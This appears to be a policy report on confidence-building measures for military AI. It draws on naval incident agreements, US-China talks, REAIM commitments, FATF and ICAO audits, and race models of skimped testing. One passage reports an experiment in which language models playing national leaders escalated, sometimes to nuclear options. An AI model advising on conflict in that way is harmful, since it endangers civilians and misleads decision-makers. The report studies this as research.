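Suppose a software fault makes an autonomous patrol boat fire on a neighbour's coastguard cutter. The neighbour's commanders think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Then the government that owns the boat phones to say it was an accident. An honest government would make that call after perhaps 90% of accidents, but an attacker might also make it after perhaps 60% of attacks, to gain time. The call therefore lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 40%.

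Suppose the two states have agreed that after any such incident the owner will also halt its other uncrewed boats nearby within ten minutes. An honest government would call and halt its boats after 90% of accidents, but an attacker would do so in only 10% of attacks, because halting the boats would spoil the attack. If the owner does both, the probability of an attack falls to 10%.

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate which measures are worth having. A useful measure requires an action that is easy for an honest state, hard for an attacker and visible to the other side. Rules of conduct also help by making dangerous encounters rarer.

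### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and crews on both sides made threatening manoeuvres. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Soviet warships had two serious collisions with American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971. Naval staff then worked out the incidents-at-sea agreement in two nine-day sessions, and the heads of the two navies signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

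A summary by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, gives the main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and not manoeuvre in heavy traffic.
- Ships that are watching the other side must keep a safe distance.
- Ships manoeuvring close together must use accepted international signals, and must tell nearby vessels when submarines are exercising.
- Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges.
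- Pilots must approach with caution and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The two navies report incidents through the naval attachés in each other's capitals and meet every year to review them. After the first review they added a protocol, signed in 1973, that forbids simulated attacks on civilian ships. The agreement leaves out some difficult subjects. It has no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence, and no minimum distances in metres, because the US Navy opposed them.

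Pedrozo (2012) writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. These figures don't account for how often the fleets met. If they had also met half as often for unrelated reasons, the number of incidents per encounter would have fallen by only 20%. The agreement's effect is also hard to isolate because Nixon and Brezhnev signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and détente might have calmed both navies anyway.

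The period after détente ended provides better evidence. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the United States complained of six violations in eight days around USS Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against this because the review existed to deal with violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts were somewhat hurt and repeatedly said that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

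In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Soviet ships resumed harassing American ones after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, and stopped after the Americans protested. Lehman was praising his own service's agreement, and nobody has published a full series of incident counts. Still, while détente may explain why the two governments signed the agreement and part of the early fall in incidents, it cannot explain why the reviews kept working in the early 1980s. The two navies held a review as late as May 2021.

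The agreement was much less useful when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The Americans were there to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied, so neither side had misunderstood the other.

### Measures that decayed

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, agreed in 1986 to make yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half of the parties have submitted one, though the share rose to a little over half in the early 2020s. Nobody checks the declarations, so submitting one proves little. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while it ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale from a defector, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992.

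The Vienna Document, which covers Europe and the former Soviet Union, has stronger rules. States must give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. If another state asks about unusual troop movements, they must answer within 48 hours, and other states may send inspectors. But a government can give shorter notice of an exercise if it gives its own troops no advance warning, and Russia used this exception heavily. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for a large exercise, just under the threshold for observers, but Western officials believed the true number was far higher. *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* called for an update after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, but states have not agreed on a major revision since 2011. In February 2022 Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure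 to ask about the Russian troops on its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later.

A hotline works only if the other side chooses to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. But Indian and Pakistani officers used their hotline to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025, when both governments wanted to stop fighting.

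The naval agreement lasted mainly because both navies benefited from it every week. A Soviet captain was as likely as an American one to die in a collision, and either side could retaliate if the other ignored the rules. Sailors could also see violations happen. Biological declarations are harder to check because they describe buildings that rivals cannot enter, and a state that complies gets little in return if others do not. Violations of the Vienna Document were often visible too, but by 2022 Russia gained more from surprise than from predictability.

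Naval officers ran the agreement themselves, which also helped (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). They could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre in private without reopening other quarrels between their governments. Air University, the US Air Force's college, adds in a review of Winkler's book that the navies cooperated partly because political tension made accidents more dangerous.

### What would an AI version give away?

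Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "incidents" agreement for autonomous vehicles in 2021. It could forbid uncrewed boats and aircraft from simulating attacks, entering formations or answering a warning shot with fire. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement asks commanders for caution and prudence, but a programmer would need to turn this into distances and speeds. If a state disclosed that its boat always turned away at 500 metres, two enemy ships could herd or trap it. The risk is realistic, since a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in 2016. States could avoid it by publishing what a vehicle must never do and keeping secret how it avoids collisions.

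Both sides would see most violations of such an agreement and record them with their sensors, but they could not tell whether a vehicle had rammed a ship because of a fault or an order. A government could blame the software for a deliberate provocation. The agreement should therefore hold the owner responsible for the vehicle's actions, whatever their cause. If the owner then corrected the fault after a complaint, one update might improve its whole fleet, and a repeated "fault" would be harder to excuse.

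A simpler idea is a light, flag or radio signal that marks a vehicle as uncrewed. The signal should mean only that nobody is aboard, because many vehicles can switch between remote control and autonomy during a mission. A rival would then know that it could seize or sink the vehicle without killing anyone, which makes an attack more tempting but a war over it less likely. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. States would have more reason to pass off uncrewed boats as crewed than the reverse. A recorded voice could answer the radio, so the lie might last until someone boarded the boat. Few commanders would use such signals in wartime, when they would help the enemy choose targets.

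Governments could also give notice of dangerous tests, as the United States and Russia have long done for launches of long-range missiles. Notice of a drone-swarm trial would reveal its time and area, and a rival would probably send a ship to watch. The rival might also learn how quickly the programme was advancing, which can raise the danger in some models of an arms race. Satellites and radar would often detect a large unannounced outdoor test. They would not detect a test run entirely on computers, so an agreement should cover only tests that could hurt someone or look like an attack. A government can conceal its intentions even while giving truthful notice. Some of the Russian troops who invaded Ukraine in February 2022 had come to Belarus for an announced exercise.

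Exchanging safety practices gives a rival more useful knowledge. An army that explained how it tests a target recogniser against camouflage netting might help an enemy build a better recogniser. As with a shared testing standard, states would therefore have to share only general methods and keep their test conditions and results secret. A rival could not tell whether a state followed the practices it described. That matters less than with other declarations, because the rival's engineers can test for themselves whether a method works, even if the state that described it never uses it.

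The most developed proposal is to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, which the United States and China endorsed in November 2024. Making this commitment reveals almost nothing about a state's weapons. However, if only a few people can order a launch, a rival might decide that it could prevent retaliation by killing them. Soviet planners feared such an attack and built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if the leadership died.

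A false promise about military AI would probably go unnoticed for years. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with Soviet missiles under a Cold War treaty that banned one type but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do, or whether a command centre has connected one to its launch system.

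The promise also doesn't cover the advice AI gives to leaders. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch because a model had misread a radar picture. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link its command networks, which uses AI to help interpret incoming information, also covers nuclear communications. They describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are now old, and a game differs from a real command centre, but a promise that covered warning and advice as well as the final order would address more of the danger.

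### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Progress was slow until 2026. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing that May, China announced an AI dialogue, but the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

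In September, the United States and China agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. American documents refer to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

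Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second wording would allow a general to order an offensive and leave thousands of munitions to choose their own targets.

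Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, is even vaguer. In it, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention its military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

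Some experts want the channel to cover more dangerous cases. In September a group of American and Chinese security specialists warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the other side might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A hotline would need officers on duty at all hours with permission to share technical details immediately, because asking political leaders first would take too long.

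Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI in nuclear systems may offer better prospects for agreement than either AI or nuclear weapons alone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so older forms of nuclear cooperation have little momentum. China and the United States have also agreed on the basic principle, but not on which systems it covers. The November dialogue should probably have started with that question.

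### Do talks help the rival?

NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy in Washington, argues from history against relying on talks. Relations usually have to improve before arms control can succeed, although governments often hope that arms control will improve them. While two states remain hostile, their negotiators start to value continuing the talks more than what the talks achieve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, worries instead that dialogue could "drift toward global governance" and restrict American AI.

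Talks can also favour the more secretive side. The United States publishes its rules for autonomous weapons, holds congressional hearings about them and has a press that reports leaks, so Chinese officials already know more about American practice than Americans know about Chinese practice. China can also withdraw from talks as a punishment, as it did in August 2022, when it suspended several military channels after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. If Americans come to value a channel highly, China can use the threat of suspending it as leverage.

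Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, replies to part of this by noting that the current proposals would neither slow American innovation nor change the balance of power. The proposals have no means of enforcement or verification, and Lonergan would judge them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The Soviet record supports that distinction, since hostility blocked limits on weapons in the early 1980s but the naval reviews continued. If the United States lost a channel that carries only warnings, it would be no worse off than before the channel existed, provided commanders had not given up other precautions because of it.

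The objection is stronger against exchanging test methods, because China would keep that knowledge even if the talks collapsed. A more reliable Chinese weapon would be less likely to start a war by accident but more dangerous in a war that began for other reasons. American officials should therefore share methods for preventing unintended launches and attacks more readily than methods for accurately recognising camouflaged targets.

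Pedrozo credits the 1972 agreement with reducing incidents but opposed copying it with China. According to UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo argued partly that China's navy lacked global reach and that an agreement would raise its standing. That argument is much weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. But Pedrozo also argued that the two countries disagree fundamentally about the law of the sea. China objects to American military surveillance near its coast, and may see rules that make those patrols safer as a favour to the United States.

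The record of their existing maritime agreement gives some support to this view. The agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in 1998, borrowed many provisions from the 1972 text, including yearly consultations, but left out its system of signals, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. It did not prevent the 2001 collision. An agreement on uncrewed vehicles could avoid the legal dispute by covering only how they behave when they meet, without settling whose waters they are in. China's interest in such rules should grow as it sends more of its drones far from home.

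## Can international bodies set standards without a treaty?

While the United States and China negotiate with each other, most other governments have tried to influence military AI through voluntary commitments. These are quicker to agree than a treaty, and a state that objects cannot block them, as it can at the weapons convention in Geneva. In November, the convention's members put off deciding whether their next instrument will be binding. Once a voluntary commitment has been made, it is difficult to get armed forces to act differently.

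### What governments have promised

The best-known commitments come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Officials, companies and researchers attend, and governments may then endorse a non-binding text. At the first summit, the United States proposed its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

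| Commitment | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

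The A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), is the most practical of the three. It invites states to approve each system only for uses in which they have tested it, review its legality, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and name a national official for responsible AI. It also encourages them to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, and to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. But states need to share information only where this is consistent with national security. Because many of the items begin with a word such as "consider" or "encourage", a government could also endorse the whole text and do nothing without breaking any promise.

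States that endorse the Political Declaration commit to conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-risk uses, training operators to resist automation bias, testing systems for defined uses and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States dropped an early passage on human control of nuclear weapons before the final version came out in November 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the new signatories as the most important part of the November update. They included the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya, but China and Russia never joined. Directive 3000.09 already required most of these measures for American autonomous weapons, so the declaration required little change from the United States, its sponsor. Signatories do not have to report publicly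 on what they have done.

The Netherlands also set up a Global Commission on REAIM, with 17 commissioners and a former South Korean foreign minister, Byung-se Yun, as chair. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), made five core recommendations. RSIS found only two of them in the A Coruña text: to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible for it. States left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks they were wary of paying for new bodies. Any organisation would need something like that forum and network to keep technical standards up to date.

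### Who stayed out, and why

The United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The 2025 resolution still passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. The American delegation called it the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Pentagon still requires testing and legal reviews under its own directive, so Washington seems to object more to international oversight than to the practices themselves. China's reasons for withholding support after 2023 are less clear.

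Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, only 35 signed the joint declaration on the day, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Ten more signed later. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries stay free. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly.

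Many states had more ordinary reasons for not endorsing the earlier texts. At UNIDIR's 2025 consultations, Afina heard that some governments did not want to commit themselves before they had a national AI policy. Some saw the Seoul text only at the summit, too late to get approval at home. Hosts had sometimes invited two ministries of the same government separately, which set them against each other. Several Latin American states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, worried that the Seoul text would help legitimise nuclear weapons by mentioning them. Others thought the process was too Western or preferred to work through the UN.

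The UN held its first meeting on the wider military uses of AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. According to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), the talks ran to thirteen sessions and began with what "AI in the military domain" means. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The United States did not attend, and Russia rejected any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, but they agreed on little else.

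Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that a General Assembly committee voted on 30 October for more talks, in the form of a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, with 171 states in favour. The same committee's vote a year earlier had 163 in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Nearly all states therefore support discussing military AI, and their number is still growing, but far fewer support the more specific A Coruña text. Kenya is due to host the next REAIM summit in April 2027.

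### Has any state changed its practice?

The best evidence that these commitments matter comes from the 2025 consultations, where some officials told Afina that the REAIM texts had informed their national strategies, military guidelines and legal reviews of weapons. African governments reported the most activity. Many of their AI strategies, finished or in progress, dated from 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited REAIM's regional meetings.

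This is weak evidence of an effect. Governments everywhere were writing AI strategies in those years, and officials at a REAIM consultation had reason to speak well of REAIM. Afina also found that states with an existing national policy had found it easier to endorse the texts, so endorsement may often reflect a policy a state already had rather than cause it to adopt one. Showing a real change would require an example of an armed force that delayed, retested or rejected a system because of a commitment its government had made, and no public example is known.

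The meetings could still be useful if they taught officials what to ask for. A ministry that has never bought a target recogniser might learn from another ministry's experience to demand results from tests on its own terrain. But this would help only if someone in the ministry could judge those results.

### A consortium that writes test standards

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a permanent consortium, which states would join voluntarily, to set shared test standards. Members would revise the standards as new failures came to light, but each would still test its own systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this to how engineers maintain internet protocols and to international systems for auditing financial risk.

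Members of the consortium would gain a vote on the standards, and small ones would gain access to expertise that they could not afford alone. A vote is a modest incentive, however. If the consortium published its standards, a state could follow the useful parts without joining. Membership would be worth more if other governments treated it as a reason to trust a country's weapons, but then somebody would have to check that members did the tests.

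Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance without requiring states to disclose sensitive details, but they don't explain how. One answer is to audit the testing authority rather than the weapon. Reviewers from other members could ask whether the authority can refuse a weapon, whether it hid some of the test terrain from the developers, and whether it tested the imaginary munition again after the latest retraining. They could check dates, signatures and procedures without learning which kind of camouflage defeats the recogniser.

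Such an audit would catch a country that had no serious testing. It would be much worse at catching one with good procedures and bad tests, since reviewers would not see the results. The host could also choose which files to show. Allies with security clearances could look at a random sample of real tests, but China and the United States would hardly admit each other's reviewers on those terms. A consortium with demanding audits would therefore probably include only friendly states.

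European armed forces already do something similar for aircraft. Since 2008, their airworthiness authorities have written common requirements through a forum at the European Defence Agency. The requirements bind a country only once it adopts them into its own rules, and the authorities assess one another before relying on one another's certificates. This shows that militaries can accept peer review of their regulators, at least among allies and for machines whose failures can kill their own crews.

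### Why governments fear a bad financial review

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories, most of them through regional partner bodies, have agreed to follow its 40 recommendations.

Experts from other countries review each country's laws, visit to interview officials and bankers, and grade both the laws and how well they work. The members debate the experts' report and publish it. A country with serious failings usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms to complete. The FATF reserves a "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Banks elsewhere then question customers from the listed country more closely or stop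 dealing with them, because the banks fear fines from their own regulators.

In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki's 2016 study of bank payment messages found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments. The effect also varies widely. The United Arab Emirates, for example, attracted record foreign investment while it was on the list from 2022 to 2024.

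Governments do respond to grey-listing. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and completed 34 required actions before it came off in 2022. During that time, its courts convicted militant leaders whom it had long left alone. The FATF's 2022 review found that countries had satisfactory laws for 76% of its requirements, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were much worse at enforcing those laws. An AI consortium should expect the same pattern, with governments writing policies and appointing responsible officers long before they improve their tests. Auditors would therefore have to grade the testing itself.

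### Why governments fear a bad aviation audit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rests on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, but it cannot fine a country or ground an airline. States may declare that they will not follow a standard. ICAO offered voluntary safety assessments from 1996 and made audits compulsory for all its members in 1999. The auditors examine the national regulator rather than individual aircraft, checking whether it has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and the power to act on what they find. The convention does not cover military aircraft.

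Thailand's experience shows how an audit can force a country to change. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious problems, mainly in how the Thai regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its regulator, brought in British advisers and made its international airlines apply for certification again. ICAO lifted its public warning about Thailand in 2017. By 2019 the country's audit score had risen from about a third to about two-thirds.

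The score measures oversight, not accidents. The average for all countries was still only a little over two-thirds in the early 2020s. Flying has become much safer since 1999, but better aircraft, training and navigation make it hard to tell how much of this is due to the audits. The Thai case shows that a body with almost no power of its own can change a regulator quickly when other countries act on its findings.

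### Which of these pressures exist in defence?

Alliances have a fairly close counterpart to landing rights. Armies that fight together share airspace, bases and targeting data, so each has reason to care whether the other's systems work. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. A British commander who remembers that might reasonably refuse to send aircraft near an allied air-defence system without proof that it had been tested for that airspace. NATO could require such proof before connecting a system to a shared network. Its members already agree on common standards for ammunition, communications and much else.

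But a small member that cannot defend itself without American help is unlikely to exclude an American system, whereas the Pentagon could easily exclude a small member's. Pressure from allies would also focus on the risks they notice, mainly friendly fire and incompatible equipment. It would protect foreign civilians less, unless an ally's lawyers or voters objected to sharing responsibility for their deaths.

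Export sales could provide the same kind of leverage as bank access, but less of it. Suppose a group of buyers agreed not to order the imaginary munition unless the seller's government belonged to the consortium and had passed its latest review. The company would want its government to pass, much as Pakistani banks wanted their country off the grey list. A standard test report could give buyers the information they asked for at UNIDIR's consultations. But few of them wanted independent review, and without it they would be relying on a government that wanted the sale.

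The comparison with banks is also weak because a weapons buyer loses something by refusing to buy. Thousands of banks react to a FATF listing because each fears its own regulator, and no government has to decide to punish the listed country. But a country under attack will take a poorly documented drone over no drone, and if one supplier fails its review, another may sell the same buyer something worse.

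Neither pressure applies to a weapon that a country builds for itself and uses alone. Israel does not need foreign orders or an ally's network to use Lavender. China and Russia can equip their forces with little regard for which systems NATO would connect to its own. The consortium would therefore have the least influence over the systems that most worry other countries.

### If a major power leaves

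Civilian bodies have trouble disciplining large countries too. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it. ICAO issued a public safety warning about Russia in 2022, after Russia added leased foreign aircraft to its own register while they were still on foreign ones. Russian airlines kept flying at home and to friendly countries. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

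Still, none of these disputes destroyed the organisation, because everyone else still needed banking and air travel. REAIM's participants do not depend on it in the same way. It has lost the support of both leading AI powers, and at least a quarter fewer states endorsed the A Coruña text than the Seoul one. RSIS nonetheless thinks that middle powers can keep the process going, since they started it.

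A consortium could survive an American departure in the same way, but it would lose much of the world's experience of testing military AI. The remaining members might also weaken the standards to tempt the United States back. They could resist this more easily if they had already written the standards into their own purchasing rules, which would apply to American companies even if the United States left. Few of them would refuse to buy an American fighter jet because it lacked a test report, so they would do better to apply the rules to drones first. Turkey, Ukraine, South Korea and several other states that endorsed the A Coruña text make drones, so a buyer that rejects one could buy from another supplier.

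## Can the pace of development and fielding be checked?

A government that has promised to test its weapons may still rush the tests if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice*. They describe a race to build the first very powerful AI, but say the model can apply to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

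### A model of a race

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

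Suppose two teams race, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with full precautions, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. The added risk of disaster offsets only half a point of that gain, because it matters only in the half of races the team would have won anyway. So the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls. The gain and the loss balance when both teams have cut safety to one half, which means the race ends in disaster half the time.

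In general, uninformed teams settle at s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower s because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own shortcuts. Knowing everyone's capabilities also raises the danger. The leading team then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, which in a close race is almost none. With μ and e at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

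| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

Adding rivals sometimes reduces the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than shortcuts, only weak teams take shortcuts, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Enmity has a larger effect. In the two-team example, halving it removes the risk entirely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

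In the model, a country can also benefit from testing fully even when its rival cuts corners. Suppose a law holds one of two uninformed teams to full safety, and the other team knows this. The other team's best response is to lower its safety only to about 82%, since it no longer has to keep up with its rival's cuts. It wins two races in three, but the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the team bound by the law wins safely in 33% of races instead of 25%. This result depends on a defeat being no worse than a disaster. A government that would much rather suffer a disaster than see its enemy succeed may do better by continuing to race.

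Newer models give different results on secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas firms that keep adjusting their speed can hold back for as long as they see each other doing so. States would therefore do better to show each other evidence of restraint than of how close the race is.

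People seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. However, they were playing a game, and defence ministries may behave differently.

The percentages can't be used as forecasts for weapons, because the model assumes that one team takes the whole prize and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. An army that fields the imaginary munition second still has a munition, and a mistake kills whoever is near the target. But weapons developers are also tempted to skimp on testing, most strongly where shortcuts save the most time.

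### Is military AI an arms race?

Armstrong's model assumes a race, but Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military AI is not an arms race in the usual sense. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4% or 5%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology like electricity, and most investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

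The spending figures are now old. The defence bill that Congress was negotiating in December 2026 would authorise $1.15 trillion, compared with about $900 billion a year earlier. But most of that money is not for AI, and China's official defence budget has recently grown by only about 7% a year, so Wallace's definition still does not fit well.

Scharre thinks the competition is better described as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. He worries that armed forces will field systems before testing them properly. This happened with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. A helicopter that descends too fast can sink into its own turbulent air and lose lift. Testers planned 103 tests of this effect on the V-22 but flew only 33 because they were under pressure to keep to the schedule.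 In April 2000 the effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

No other country was about to field a rival to the V-22 aircraft, and its programme manager blamed a funding deadline for the pressure to cut corners. Ending competition between states would therefore remove only some of that pressure. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

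### Where someone can slow a programme down

The Pentagon pays for weapons in stages, and Congress can hold back part of a budget until it receives a report or a test result. Withholding money is effective because contractors stop work when they are not paid. But a deadline attached to the money can cause a rush, as it did with the V-22. Funding should therefore depend on test results and stay available if testing takes longer than planned.

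The next opportunity for a check comes before full production. US law requires major weapons to pass through operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions with little involvement from the manufacturer's staff. Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to oversee this testing. The director approves the test plan and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The Pentagon may not go beyond low-rate production until Congress has that report, but it may then proceed even if the report is damning.

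The law also leaves out much of military AI. It applies mainly to expensive programmes, so it might not cover a cheap munition. In 2019 Congress created a faster route for buying software and decided that programmes using it would not count as major ones, whatever they cost. The server that recommends targets could easily be bought this way. It would also not need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

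The last check is a pause after something goes wrong. The Marines stopped flying the V-22 after another fatal crash in December 2000 and did not resume until May 2002, after engineers had redesigned parts of it. Commanders usually decide on such pauses after the event, when they are under pressure to carry on. Stock exchanges avoid this problem with "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that rival states, unlike markets, have no regulator who can impose such rules on every competitor.

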